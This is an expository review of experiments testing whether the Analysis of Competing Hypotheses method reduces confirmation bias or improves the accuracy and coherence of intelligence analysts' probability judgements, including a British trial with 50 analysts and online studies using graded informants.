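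In their second study, Dhami and co-authors tested whether analysts have the bias at all, without repeating the earlier comparison. The participants were 62 Dutch military intelligence analysts and officer cadets on the first day of a training course. They worked through four problems of the same kind, all laid out in the usual ACH matrix, but received no instruction in ACH. Judging by their answers to two of the problems taken together, 12 people (19%) relied on supporting evidence alone, 9 (15%) on contrary evidence alone, and 41 (66%) on both.

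These results are unlikely to come from guessing. All 62 participants gave answers that fitted one of the three ways of reasoning. If they had been guessing, about a quarter would have chosen hypothesis A in both problems, which fits none of the three. The Dutch participants also averaged 2.3 correct answers on a three-question test of whether people resist the first answer that comes to mind, compared with 0.5 for the students. But when the Dutch participants estimated the probabilities of two rival hypotheses, 92% gave figures that did not add up to 100%, and the average error was 15 percentage points.

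Other evidence also suggests that analysts may show little confirmation bias. In 2019 Dhami and Careless published a survey of 113 British analysts, who reported using careful strategies more often than quick, intuitive ones at three of six stages of their work and about equally often at the other three. The survey is weak evidence about bias, because people don't usually notice when they interpret reports to fit their own views. The randomised trial with 50 British analysts found little sign of confirmation bias. In 2007, a paper summarised by RTI, an American research institute, warned that critics might be over-generalising from laboratory findings on bias when they explained intelligence failures.

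The best evidence on the other side is a 1989 experiment by Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner. They gave pairs of US Army tactical analysts a battlefield scenario and asked which of three routes the enemy would take. The analysts then received three rounds of 15 reports. In each round, three reports supported each of the two most likely routes and the other nine were neutral. The analysts were generally confident in their first choice and tended to become more so, even though the reports favoured neither of the two leading routes over the other. They usually recognised when a report counted against their choice, but they gave such reports less weight than supporting ones and sometimes dismissed them as enemy deception.

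Some increase in confidence was reasonable, since evidence for the two leading routes also counts against the third. Giving less weight to contrary reports is harder to defend, and the MITRE experiment found the same pattern. The correlation between belief and later ratings was 0.23 among its experienced analysts, about half that among the inexperienced participants.

The Dutch and American results are compatible because they concern errors at different steps. The Dutch participants received ratings that someone else had made, and most of them combined the ratings sensibly. The Army analysts had to decide for themselves what each report meant, and their beliefs influenced those judgments. An analyst could easily misjudge the reports and then combine her biased ratings sensibly. ACH gives her little protection against misjudging the reports, because she still supplies every rating herself.

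Laboratory tests may also understate confirmation bias, because the participants had no reputation at stake and had not spent years defending a view of the enemy. Few experiments could reproduce the position of an analyst whose agency has already told the president what it thinks. However, Whitesmith's review of past experiments found no compelling evidence that confirmation bias or serial position effects work differently in intelligence analysis than elsewhere, so analysts are probably about as prone to them as other people.

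The reader who posted notes on Hypothesis suggested that recent experiments may have found little bias because Heuer's ideas had already spread among analysts. This is possible, since Heuer's book had been in circulation for years before most of the experiments. If so, general awareness of confirmation bias reduced it, and the experiments still give no reason to think that filling in a matrix reduces it further.

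The Dutch figures also suggest a possible drawback of ACH. Heuer's counting rule would correct the 19% who relied on supporting evidence alone, but it would also require the 66% who used both kinds of evidence to stop counting supporting evidence. The nine people who already reasoned as the rule prescribes paid the least attention to the evidence's credibility. Only a third of them changed their answer when its credibility changed, compared with 98% of those who used both kinds.

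## A randomised trial with 50 British analysts

Even if ACH doesn't reduce bias, it might still lead analysts to better answers, for instance by making them look at all the evidence. Testing this requires a problem with a known right answer, which few real intelligence questions have. Mandel et al. and Dhami et al. therefore gave working analysts an invented problem whose answer anyone can calculate from the information supplied.

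Two papers, published in 2018 and 2019, report the same experiment on 50 analysts. Dhami and colleagues studied the notes that the analysts wrote while working on the problem, and Mandel and colleagues studied a questionnaire that the analysts filled in afterwards. Because they share an experiment, the papers are not independent confirmations of any finding.

The participants were taking a training course at a British intelligence organisation. On average, they were 28 years old and had worked as analysts for 14 months. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the 50 to learn ACH first, in a half-day session with class exercises, taught by the organisation's own trainers. These analysts then had to use ACH on the problem, with a response sheet that took them through the eight steps.

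The other 25 had their ACH training after the experiment and could solve the problem however they liked. They were asked to consider how likely all the hypotheses were, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives. These instructions match the seventh step on the ACH sheet almost word for word, so the comparison group had some guidance.

### The four tribes

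In the story, the analysts' government has captured a randomly chosen man in a fictitious region called Zuma and wants to know which of four tribes he belongs to. The Acanda (5% of the population) and Conda (30%) are hostile, and the Bango (20%) and Dengo (45%) are friendly. The man has taken a truth serum, so the analysts can assume he isn't lying.

The analysts learned what percentage of each tribe had each of 12 features, and that the prisoner had six and lacked the other six. The table gives the chance that a member of each tribe would match the prisoner on each feature. Where a row lists two features, the percentages apply to each separately.

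| The prisoner | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is under 40; does not practise a religion | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| uses social media; is not from a large family | 75% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| speaks Zebin; was not educated to age 16 | 50% | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| has a job; does not have high social status | 25% | 25% | 10% | 10% |
| speaks Zimban | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| has no political affiliation | 25% | 75% | 25% | 75% |
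| wears traditional clothing; is not fair-skinned | 75% | 50% | 60% | 40% |

Naive Bayes multiplies the 12 likelihoods for each tribe together and then multiplies the result by the tribe's base rate. For the Conda, the calculation is:

0.9² × 0.25² × 0.5² × 0.1² × 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.6² × 0.30 ≈ 0.0000026

Each tribe's probability is its result divided by the total for all four. The second row below shows the same calculation as if the tribes were equally common.

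| | Acanda | Bango | Conda | Dengo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the actual base rates | 8% | 15% | 46% | 31% |
| With equal base rates | 36% | 16% | 33% | 15% |

The right answer is therefore Conda, the most probable tribe. An analyst who ignored the base rates but did everything else perfectly would choose Acanda, the rarest tribe, by a narrow margin. One who looked only at the base rates would choose Dengo.

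The calculation assumes that the features are independent within each tribe, which the problem doesn't state. The prisoner speaks both Zebin and Zimban, and a quarter of the Dengo speak each language. If speaking one is independent of speaking the other, only about 6% of the Dengo speak both, but the same quarter of the tribe might speak both. If the two groups of speakers overlapped as much as the percentages allow in every tribe, Dengo would become the most probable answer, at 57%. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that they chose to assume independence, and defend the choice because nothing the analysts wrote suggested that they had considered connections between the features.

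An analyst who follows ACH faithfully would still not arrive at Conda. Suppose she marks a feature as very inconsistent with a tribe if only 10% of its members would match the prisoner, and as inconsistent if 25% to 40% would. If the first mark counts two points and the second counts one, Acanda, Bango and Conda tie for first place with 7 points each, and Dengo, the second most probable tribe, comes last with 9. Adding the base rates as a row would push Acanda down but leave Bango level with Conda, although Conda is three times as probable.

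### How the analysts used ACH

Dhami and colleagues read each analyst's written work to see how they had reached a conclusion. Some totals for the comparison group are below 25 because some analysts' notes didn't contain the relevant working.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Listed all 12 items of evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Took diagnosticity into account | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
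| Checked how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the base rates | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Relied on inconsistent evidence alone | 5 of 25 | 0 of 20 |
| Relied on consistent evidence alone | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Scored the evidence by a consistent standard | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The first three rows favour ACH. Analysts who had learned it were more thorough and far more likely to ask what would happen if a key item were wrong. ACH's largest disadvantage was in the use of base rates. Only three people in the ACH group used them, compared with 13 in the comparison group, and a gap that large would rarely arise by chance. The ACH sheet didn't prompt analysts to use base rates, and analysts busy filling in a matrix may not have seen where they belonged. But almost half of the comparison group ignored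 them too.

Most of the trained analysts disregarded ACH's central rule of counting only the evidence against each hypothesis. Nineteen of the 25 added up the evidence on both sides, as most of the comparison group did. This was probably an improvement on the rule, but it means that the experiment tested what analysts do after a course in ACH rather than exactly the method in Heuer's book. Dhami and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Trent, Voshell and Patterson in which army intelligence officers resisted more strongly, avoiding ACH even after training and repeated instructions.

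The two groups' methods differed less than one might expect from the design. Fourteen analysts in the comparison group drew a table with hypotheses across the top and evidence down the side without being told to. Another two drew one the other way round.

Only one person in the ACH group applied the same standard to every item when marking it as consistent or inconsistent. Analysts using the ACH sheet had to double a mark if the information was "particularly compelling", but the sheet didn't define how compelling it had to be. Mandel and colleagues use an invented example to show how analysts who agree about the evidence can still reach different conclusions. Three analysts agree that five items count against hypothesis A, none of them strongly, and that three somewhat stronger items count against hypothesis B. All three count five points against A. The first doubles every mark against B,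 for a total of six, and so favours A. The second doubles two of the three, which makes a tie. The third doubles none and favours B.

Nine of the 25 analysts in the ACH group reached a conclusion that didn't match their final matrix. Heuer allowed analysts to overrule the matrix, so these mismatches aren't necessarily mistakes. But when the matrix points to one tribe and the analyst chooses another, a colleague reading the analysis can't tell why, which weakens the claim that ACH leaves a record others can check. The comparison group had no such mismatches, but that result covers only the 16 people whose notes contained some kind of scoring.

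Dhami and colleagues also looked for several forms of confirmation bias and found little in either group. Nearly everyone considered all four tribes, which is unsurprising because the problem named them. Few people relied on supporting evidence alone. When 18 of the ACH analysts listed future developments to watch for, 22 of their suggestions would have supported their conclusions, 19 would have counted against them and 27 could have done either.

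### How accurate the answers were

In the ACH group, 9 of 25 analysts (36%) chose Conda. In the comparison group, 8 of 24 did (33%), and one person gave no conclusion. Guessing would have produced about 25%, and the combined 17 out of 49 is not far enough above that to rule out luck.

The trial was too small for the almost identical percentages to show that ACH makes no difference. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 24 percentage points worse with ACH to 29 points better.

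The analysts did no better at putting all four tribes in order. One of the 25 ACH analysts got the full order right, as did two of the 16 in the comparison group who had written a conclusion about every tribe. Twenty of the ACH analysts gave two or more tribes the same rank, compared with three of those 16. Dhami and colleagues attribute the ties partly to the marking scale, which reduces exact percentages to a few categories.

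On the questionnaire, analysts gave the probability that the prisoner belonged to each tribe. Mandel and colleagues scored the answers by mean absolute error, the average distance between an analyst's four probabilities and the naive Bayes probabilities. For example, an analyst who answered 30%, 40%, 60% and 40% would be wrong by 22, 25, 14 and 9 percentage points, for a mean error of 17.5 points, or 0.175. The ACH group had a mean error of 0.26, and the comparison group 0.21.

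This difference favours the comparison group but is not statistically significant. If ACH had no effect on accuracy, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 14% of the time (p = .14), which is above the usual 5% threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of ACH runs from a 0.02 decrease in error to a 0.11 increase. So ACH may have reduced accuracy somewhat or not at all, but it is unlikely to have improved accuracy much on this task.

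Mandel and colleagues report the p-value plainly, but then write that ACH had "a small detrimental effect" on some measures and that the analysts not assigned to use it did better. Those statements describe the 50 analysts in the trial, but they are too strong as conclusions about ACH, because a true difference of the size observed would reach significance in an experiment this small only about one time in three. For the same reason, the lack of significance is not evidence that ACH is harmless.

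Both groups did badly. They did better than random guessing, since drawing four numbers at random between 0 and 100% gives an average error of 0.33. But they would have done better still by ignoring all the information and writing 25% four times, which gives an error of about 0.13, or by copying the base rates, which gives about 0.10. Mandel and colleagues suggest that this poor overall performance may matter more than the comparison between the groups, since the problem was arguably much easier than an analyst's ordinary work.

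In a further analysis, Jon Baron scaled each analyst's four figures to add up to 100% and compared their error with the error expected if the same figures were shuffled at random among the tribes. The error was 0.13 for the original answers and 0.16 for the shuffled ones, so the answers had little to do with the particular tribes. When answers contain so little information about which hypothesis is more probable, it is hard to detect in an experiment whether a method improves them.

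### Probabilities that add up to 177%

The prisoner belongs to exactly one tribe, so the four probabilities should add up to 1. On average, they added up to 1.77 in the ACH group and 1.54 in the comparison group. The difference between the groups is again not statistically significant (p = .13).

The analysts also estimated how likely the prisoner was to be hostile and how likely he was to be friendly. These two probabilities added up to 0.95 in the ACH group and 0.98 in the comparison group, close to the correct total of 1. Since "hostile" meant "Acanda or Conda" and "friendly" meant "Bango or Dengo", the same analysts' probabilities for the four individual tribes should have had the same total, but they added up to much more.

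Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. People tend to give the parts of a possibility a higher total probability than the whole. In an earlier study, Mandel asked students for the probability of a terrorist attack, and for the separate probabilities of an attack by Al Qaeda and an attack by anyone else. The two separate probabilities added up to 2.4 times the probability of any attack. Support theory, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, attributes the effect to how people compare a possibility with its alternatives. Someone judging whether the prisoner is Conda thinks of specific reasons why the prisoner might be, but lumps the other three tribes together as "not Conda" and gives them too little weight. She then does the same for each of the other tribes.

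There is no sign that ACH helped with this, even though it makes analysts compare the hypotheses side by side. A defender could reply that ACH only ranks hypotheses, so the analysts may have treated the probabilities as relative scores without caring about the total. This would excuse the incorrect totals, and much of the error in the ACH group did come from figures that were too high overall. Once Mandel and colleagues adjusted everyone's probabilities to add up to 1, the difference in error between the groups shrank to 0.01.

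ACH did not improve the ranking either. Mandel and colleagues correlated the order of each analyst's probabilities with the correct order. The correlation averaged 0.29 with ACH and 0.24 without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

### Better judgements of evidence, without better answers

ACH had one large and clear benefit, which was to help analysts judge how useful each feature was. After giving their probabilities, the analysts rated the usefulness of each of the 12 features. Mandel and colleagues compared these ratings with each feature's probability gain, the expected rise in the chance of naming the right tribe from knowing that feature. The average correlation was 0.68 in the ACH group and 0.17 in the comparison group. If ACH had no effect on these ratings, a difference this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand experiments.

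The analysts who used ACH were much better at recognising which features were useful, but they did not give better answers. Mandel and colleagues suggest that working across the rows makes analysts think about each piece of evidence, but that ACH gives them only a crude rule for combining the evidence. They call this explanation speculative, but it fits the finding that most of the ACH group ignored the base rates and produced tied rankings.

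Another possible reason is that two of the most useful features cancel out exactly for this prisoner. Probability gain measures how useful a feature is on average, before anyone knows whether the prisoner has it. By this measure, speaking Zimban and having a political affiliation are two of the four most useful features, with a gain of about 11 percentage points each. But this prisoner speaks Zimban, which favours Acanda and Conda by 3 to 1, and has no political affiliation, which favours Bango and Dengo by 3 to 1.

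Neither clothing nor skin colour can change the best guess on its own, so each has a probability gain of zero. But together they determine which of the two leading tribes, Conda or Dengo, is more likely. The base rates favour Dengo by 3 to 2, and the other ten features combined favour neither tribe. Clothing and skin colour together favour Conda by 2.25 to 1, which is enough to put it ahead. An analyst who dropped those two rows in step 4, because 60% and 40% seemed too close to matter, would have chosen Dengo even if she had calculated everything else correctly.

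Mandel and colleagues also found that people in the comparison group whose ratings followed probability gain more closely tended to make smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42), while the ACH group showed almost no such relationship (−0.10). They took this to mean that ACH separates judging evidence from judging hypotheses. The evidence for this is thin, because with 25 people in each group, two correlations can easily differ this much by chance. Nearly everyone in the ACH group also rated the features fairly well, so there was little variation in the quality of their ratings to relate to accuracy.

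The results on consistency need similar caution. Dhami and colleagues report that analysts who scored the evidence by a consistent standard were right more often than those who did not (4 out of 5 against 9 out of 29), as were analysts who combined the evidence consistently (12 out of 31 against 2 out of 9). They call both differences significant, but they used McNemar's test, which here compares the number of consistent analysts with the number who were right, not whether the consistent ones were right more often. Fisher's exact test does test this, and it gives p-values of about .06 and .45. Consistency may well help, but these results are only weak evidence that it does.

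### Whether the task was fair to ACH

The experiment is a fair test of the organisation's ACH training, because it used the organisation's own course and agencies teach ACH to new analysts. But these analysts were beginners with half a day's training, so the results don't show what experts can do with the method. Heuer expected people to get better at ACH with practice, and an expert might have marked the evidence more consistently.

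Another objection is that the base rates determine the answer and ACH has no step for them. Dhami and colleagues acknowledge that ACH will depart from Bayes' rule when the base rates are very unequal, as they were here. If the base rates had been equal, ignoring them would have done no harm, but ACH would still not have solved the problem. The right answer would have been Acanda, and the inconsistency scores would still have tied it with Bango, which would have been less than half as probable.

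The exact percentages are the least realistic part of the task, since no one tells an analyst that 75% of a hostile group uses social media. Analysts also rarely have a complete list of hypotheses. Both papers argue, however, that a well-defined problem should have made ACH easier to use, and that there is no reason to expect it to work better when the evidence is vague, unreliable or deceptive.

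This is a good reply about combining evidence. If analysts can't get the right answer from a matrix when they know every likelihood, guessing the likelihoods is unlikely to help. The reply is less convincing about the rest of the method. The task supplied the hypotheses, fitted all the evidence on a page and ruled out lying, so it removed most of the difficulties that Heuer designed the other steps to address. Exact numbers may also have favoured the comparison group. Eight of its members added up the percentages for each tribe, which is crude but keeps the difference between 60% and 90%. The ACH group had to turn the same percentages into letters, which would have lost less information if the reports had been vague.

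The researchers also did not vary the problem. All 50 analysts judged the same prisoner, and the share of right answers depends heavily on his description. If he had been fair-skinned but otherwise the same, the most probable tribe would have been Dengo, at 49%, and anyone who simply picked the largest tribe would have been right. ACH, with the marks used earlier, would have chosen Bango, which would have had a probability of 16%.

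## Tests with uncertain and duplicated evidence

The 50 British analysts worked with exact percentages and a prisoner who couldn't lie. Real sources are harder to use. Part of the American case for invading Iraq in 2003 came from an informant code-named Curveball, who falsely claimed to have worked as a chemical engineer in Iraq's biological weapons programme.

Two experiments published in 2020 each added a difficulty missing from the trial. Karvetski and Mandel gave people vaguely worded reports from informants of varying reliability. In *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) kept the evidence exact but made two items duplicates of each other.

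### Grading the sources

Under NATO's intelligence doctrine, analysts grade a report with a letter for the source and a number for the information. The system is known as the Admiralty code.

The letters run from A, for a source the analyst trusts completely, to E, for one she does not trust at all. The numbers run from 1, for information she fully believes, to 5, for information she thinks improbable. A report graded C3 has a "fairly reliable" source and "possibly true" information.

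The scales also include F and 6, which the analyst gives when there is no basis for any other grade, as with a new informant who has no track record. They are not the worst grades on the scales.

Karvetski and Mandel recruited 227 Canadian graduates online. The participants, whose average age was 41, judged six of the graffiti cases described earlier, in which the suspect was either a gang member or a street artist. Each case included a background check with a finding of "likely" or "highly likely" for one of the two possibilities, and claims from two informants graded A1, C3 or F3.

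Before they saw any cases, the participants said what probability each of these five expressions conveyed to them. For the grades, they gave the probability that a claim from an informant with that grade would be accurate. Mandel and Dhami had asked 82 intelligence experts about the same grades in an unpublished survey.

| Expression | Graduates' average | Experts' average |
|---|---|---|
| Highly likely | 77% | not reported |
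| Likely | 68% | not reported |
| A1 | 83% | 93% |
| C3 | 59% | 61% |
| F3 | 44% | 53% |

The graduates expected about one in six claims to be false even when the informant was "completely reliable" and the claim "completely credible".

### A Bayesian answer for each participant

Nobody can calculate the right probability from a report that something is "likely", but if a participant takes "likely" to mean 75%, Bayes' rule determines what she should conclude. Karvetski and Mandel used each participant's own figures to calculate a Bayesian answer for every case. They treated the background check as the base rate and assumed that an informant names the suspect's true type as often as the participant thinks such informants do.

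In their worked example, the background check says the suspect is likely to be a street artist. An F3 informant agrees, but an A1 informant calls him a gang member. The participant has translated "likely" as 75%, F3 as 55% and A1 as 95%. Her odds that he is a gang member should therefore be:

(25/75) × (45/55) × (95/5) ≈ 5.2

This is a probability of about 84%. The F3 informant makes little difference, while the A1 informant multiplies the odds by 19 and outweighs the other two items together.

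The inconsistency scores calculated earlier for this case, 2.5 against "gang member" and 4 against "street artist", favour the same answer. The scores don't show how probable that answer is, because ACH has no formula for converting them into probabilities. Participants who used ACH had to make that conversion themselves. They had read a one-page overview of the method, and then followed steps in the survey to enter the ratings and add them up for each case. The control group received the same cases without any technique.

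### Coherence with and without ACH

Karvetski and Mandel compared the two groups on several tests of coherence. The table gives the results for all participants together, except where the groups came close to differing.

| Test | Result | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the hypothesis they had just called more probable | 74% of cases | not significant (p = .25) |
| Average gap between answers to mirrored cases | 22 points with ACH, 18 without | borderline (p = .051) |
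| Amount by which the two probabilities exceeded 100% | 13 to 21 points | not significant (p = .22) |
| Favoured the same hypothesis as their own Bayesian answer | 65% of cases | not significant (p = .65) |
| Average distance from their own Bayesian answer | 31 points | not significant (p = .31) |

In the first test, participants recommended the hypothesis they had just rated as less probable in about a quarter of cases. It should have been easy to be consistent, because they made each recommendation immediately after giving the two probabilities, with the case file still on the screen. If they rated the hypotheses as equally probable, either recommendation counted as consistent. Some of these online volunteers were probably not paying much attention, which would make any benefit of ACH harder to detect.

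For the second test, the six cases formed three pairs. The cases in a pair were identical except that "gang member" and "street artist" were swapped, so a consistent person would swap her two probabilities as well. If she gave 70% for gang member and 40% for street artist in one case, a perfect swap would be 40% and 70% in the other. If she instead gave 45% and 60%, her answers would be off by 5 and 10 points, an average of 7.5.

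Karvetski and Mandel conclude that ACH made people slightly less reliable on this test. They suggest that the extra steps may have added noise, since users have to interpret undefined terms such as "consistent" again in each case. That is plausible, but the statistical evidence is weak. If ACH had no effect, six independent comparisons between the groups would still produce at least one p-value this low about a quarter of the time. The result counts against the claim that ACH makes judgements more consistent, but it does not establish that ACH makes them less consistent.

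The excess over 100% grew with the total amount of evidence. It was smallest, at 13 points, in the pair of cases with the weakest evidence overall, and largest, at 21 points, in the pair where an A1 informant contradicted a "highly likely" background check. People seem to have raised their estimate of each hypothesis because there was good evidence for it, without lowering their estimate of the other to match. By contrast, when the British analysts judged only two possibilities, their figures for "hostile" and "friendly" added up to almost exactly 100%. The excess contradicts support theory, which allows the probabilities of a possibility's parts to add up to more than that of the whole, but requires the probabilities of two complementary hypotheses to add up to 100%.

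The last result in the table means that the participants were hardly more accurate than someone who answered 50% every time. The Bayesian answers they were compared with were on average 33 points from 50%, so always answering 50% would have missed them by that much. After Karvetski and Mandel scaled each pair of probabilities to add up to 100%, the participants' own answers were on average only 13 points from 50%. Psychologists call this conservatism, which means changing one's mind less than the evidence warrants, and ACH did not reduce it.

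The researchers' calculation of the Bayesian answers probably exaggerates the conservatism. Nearly a third of the participants had translated at least one expression as 0% or 100%, which the researchers changed to 0.01% or 99.99% so that Bayes' rule would work. If the participant in the worked example had translated A1 as 100%, her Bayesian answer would have been 99.96% instead of 84%. But someone who drags a slider to the end of the scale may mean only that she trusts the informant a lot.

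People who gave the F3 grade less than 50% may have meant that they had no idea whether to believe the informant. But in the calculation, a figure below 50% means that he is usually wrong, so when he says "street artist", the probability of "gang member" goes up.

Neither problem makes the comparison between the groups unfair. Everyone translated the expressions before hearing about ACH, and the two groups' translations did not differ significantly. The experiment was also much larger than most tests of ACH. If the groups were about equal in size, it had roughly a 96% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect (0.5 standard deviations) on an average score and a 62% chance of detecting a smaller one (0.3). The lack of any benefit is therefore fairly good evidence that ACH doesn't help much with coherence, at least for untrained people.

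Coherence is only indirect evidence of accuracy here, because the suspects were fictitious and no case had a true answer. A participant who thought that A1 informants were usually wrong could reason coherently from that belief and still be badly mistaken. Karvetski and Mandel defend coherence as a rough guide by citing studies in which more coherent forecasters were also more accurate. Collins, Mandel and Karvetski (2023) found two reasons for such a link. Accuracy scores partly depend on obeying the rules of probability, and coherent people tend to know more. But they also found that giving more weight to coherent people's judgements sometimes makes the combined judgement less accurate.

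### Evidence that favours neither side

Karvetski and Mandel used the ratings in the ACH group's matrices to look for pseudo-diagnosticity. Suppose a participant thinks an F3 informant is right half the time. If the informant says the suspect is a street artist, that claim is equally probable whether or not it is true. The participant should give it the same rating under both hypotheses, so that it favors neither.

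Instead, participants tended to rate such claims as favouring whichever hypothesis the informant had named. On average, a claim they considered 50% likely to be true moved the scores 0.23 points towards that hypothesis, and a claim they considered certain moved them 0.74 points. The 50% claim therefore had about 30% of the effect of a certain one, although it was worthless as evidence. The figure was similar when the researchers also awarded points for consistent evidence, in case participants had been treating consistency as a positive score.

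At that rate, an ACH user might call it a tie if one excellent (A1) informant names a gang member and three worthless (F3) informants name a street artist. By Bayes' rule, an A1 informant who is right 95% of the time favours "gang member" by 19 to 1, and adding any number of informants who are right half the time doesn't change that ratio.

Karvetski and Mandel had predicted this from research on framing, the influence of wording on judgement. If there is a 50% chance that the suspect is a street artist, there is also a 50% chance that he is a gang member, but people respond to whichever possibility the sentence mentions. The scoring table may encourage the mistake. A user who doubts an informant can rate him low on both credibility and relevance, but a "very inconsistent" mark still adds 1 point, a quarter of what it adds for the best possible source. To remove his influence, she has to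 give both hypotheses the same mark, such as neutral.

The 30% figure may be too high. A participant who translated F3 as 50% at the start might have decided, when she read the case, that this informant's report was useful after all. Her ratings would then look pseudo-diagnostic even though she had only changed her mind about him. Such changes could have been common, because the translations accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the ratings. The experiment also can't show whether ACH causes the mistake or merely fails to prevent it, because the control group did not rate the evidence.

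### Two items with the same information

Karvetski and Mandel told their participants to assume that all the evidence was independent and that the informants had never spoken to each other. Analysts often can't assume this, and duplicated evidence distorts both Heuer's count and naive Bayes. Karvetski and colleagues tested whether people notice the duplication. Volunteers playing analysts judged three exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses in a single case, and were told that the evidence was perfectly accurate. Two of the cues were perfectly correlated, so once a volunteer knew one, the other added no information.

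People who used ACH tended to rate the two cues as if they were fully independent. This tendency became stronger when the researchers made the redundancy more obvious.

Karvetski and Mandel later suggested that people failed to discount duplicates they could see because ACH encourages users to copy repeating patterns. On this account, a user who sees that two rows contain the same information copies the ratings from the first row into the second, and does so more readily when the match is more obvious. Each rating would be correct if the other row were missing, but adding them counts the same information twice, and the row-by-row procedure doesn't require users to compare items of evidence with each other. If this explanation is right, telling analysts that two reports have the same source will not be enough, and they will also need an instruction to merge the rows.

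Some people were also asked to use a method based on Bayes' rule, broken down into its parts. It didn't help them deal with the correlated evidence either, so the difficulty isn't unique to ACH. But people don't always neglect correlations. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* reports a visual task in which participants weighed correlated observations almost correctly, as if they slightly underestimated the correlation. Judging images is very different from judging informants, but the result suggests that the neglect depends on the task and is not a fixed limit on human reasoning.

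Because the evidence was exact, the researchers could score accuracy as well as coherence. Coherent probabilities for exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses add up to 100%, and the volunteers' totals were further from 100% after they used ACH than before. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a control group.

This experiment provides the clearest sign of harm among those that have measured coherence. In the British trial, the ACH group's probabilities added up to more than the comparison group's, but the difference could easily have been due to chance, and the graffiti experiment found no significant difference in the totals. A before-and-after design is more sensitive because it compares people with themselves, but people may also change their answers because they are tired or have been asked the same question twice.

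ACH reduced accuracy more when the researchers combined several people's answers. The combined judgements were more accurate before ACH than after it, and the advantage of not using ACH grew with group size.

This can happen even if the individuals are no less accurate than before, because averaging removes only the errors that differ from person to person. Suppose half of a group estimates a probability 20 points too high and the other half estimates it 20 points too low. The average is then correct. If a technique leads all of them to estimate it 20 points too high, each person is as accurate as before, but the average is wrong by 20 points. Counting the duplicated cue twice would be a shared error of this kind, though the published explanation doesn't make that specific claim. This result would matter more to an agency that pools its analysts' forecasts than to an analyst working alone.

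### Who took part, and who has checked the results

Neither experiment used working analysts, so a defender of ACH could reasonably object that results from online volunteers with brief instructions are weak evidence about a professional technique. The British trial weakens this objection, because ACH didn't improve accuracy among working analysts with half a day's training either.

ACH might also harm the best reasoners most because, as Karvetski and Mandel suggest, it may direct attention to carrying out the steps and away from the problem itself. It might help the worst reasoners. No one has tested this idea. Testing it would require measuring people's reasoning before assigning them to use ACH or not.

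Neither experiment appears to have been replicated. The closest later work is *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024), a layout study that tested only the matrix, not the whole method.

Mandel and Karvetski worked on both 2020 experiments and on the British trial, so the three results are less independent than results from three separate teams. Whitesmith and Maegherman's team worked separately from them and also found no benefit, but they measured bias, not coherence or the handling of duplicates. The evidence that ACH users count duplicates twice, and do so more readily when the duplication is obvious, comes from a single experiment.

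## The case for keeping ACH

None of the experiments has shown that ACH does serious harm, and the British analysts who learned it became much better at recognising useful evidence. Its defenders can therefore argue for keeping it even if it doesn't improve the final answer. They claim that ACH leaves a record others can check, draws attention to neglected hypotheses, shows colleagues where they disagree, and teaches good habits even to people who ignore the score. A few studies suggest that it improves the answer too.

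### Experiments in ACH's favour

In January 2000, Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, published an early test comparing structured hypothesis testing with less formal methods among analysts at the American military's regional intelligence centres. *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis*, a 2006 notice from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that the structured approach had "significant advantages". But in a 2016 RAND Corporation study, *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Artner, Girven and Bruce report that it markedly improved accuracy in only one of Folker's two experiments and had little effect in the other.

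One success in two experiments is encouraging but not strong evidence. If a method is useless, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one of the two will pass the usual 5% test. Folker's study has the advantage of using working analysts, but so did the later British trial, which found no improvement.

*Does Analysis Of Competing Hypotheses Really Work?* (2010), a post on Kristan Wheaton's intelligence analysis blog, Sources and Methods, describes an experiment that Drew Brasfield ran for his thesis at Mercyhurst. In September 2008, Brasfield gave 70 students a week to predict who would win Washington State's election for governor that November. The Democrat, Christine Gregoire, beat the Republican, Dino Rossi, by about six percentage points.

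The students who used ACH picked the winner more often than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. With about 35 students in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more about four times in ten. ACH had a clearer effect on bias. Brasfield found significant confirmation bias in the control group and almost none in the ACH group. Republican students were also far more likely to predict the Democrat's victory if they had used ACH, though this comparison involved fewer people.

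The post concludes that ACH "doesn't hurt forecasting accuracy", but the experiment was too small to establish a benefit or rule out harm. The post also argues that a method so good at removing bias would surely improve forecasts, but four years later the same blog published evidence against this.

Sources and Methods' *Reduce Bias In Analysis* (2014) reports an unpublished experiment in which 115 intelligence students had about an hour to research an upcoming presidential election in Honduras and predict the winner.

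| Group | Students | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| No ACH | 28 | 79% |
| ACH, after 20 minutes of training in weighing evidence and sources | 27 | 65% |
| ACH, with no way to mark some evidence as stronger | 30 | 53% |
| ACH, with weights but no extra training | 30 | 45% |

The group without ACH was right 79% of the time, and only the lowest-scoring ACH group, at 45%, differed from it by a statistically significant amount. Together, the three ACH groups were right about 54% of the time. If ACH made no difference, a gap that large between them and the group without ACH would arise by chance about one time in fifty, although this is a rough calculation and the experiment was not designed for that comparison.

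After making their forecasts, the students took tests for three kinds of bias, and on each test at least two of the ACH groups did better than the control group. But the group with the least confirmation bias also made the worst forecasts. Results from four groups forecasting one election can't prove that reducing bias is useless, but they do show that we shouldn't assume a method that reduces bias will also improve forecasts.

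The two experiments may have had different results because Brasfield's students had a week and the later students had an hour. If filling in a matrix took part of the hour, the ACH groups had less time to read about Honduras. That would also be a problem for an analyst with a short deadline, but not for one with a month.

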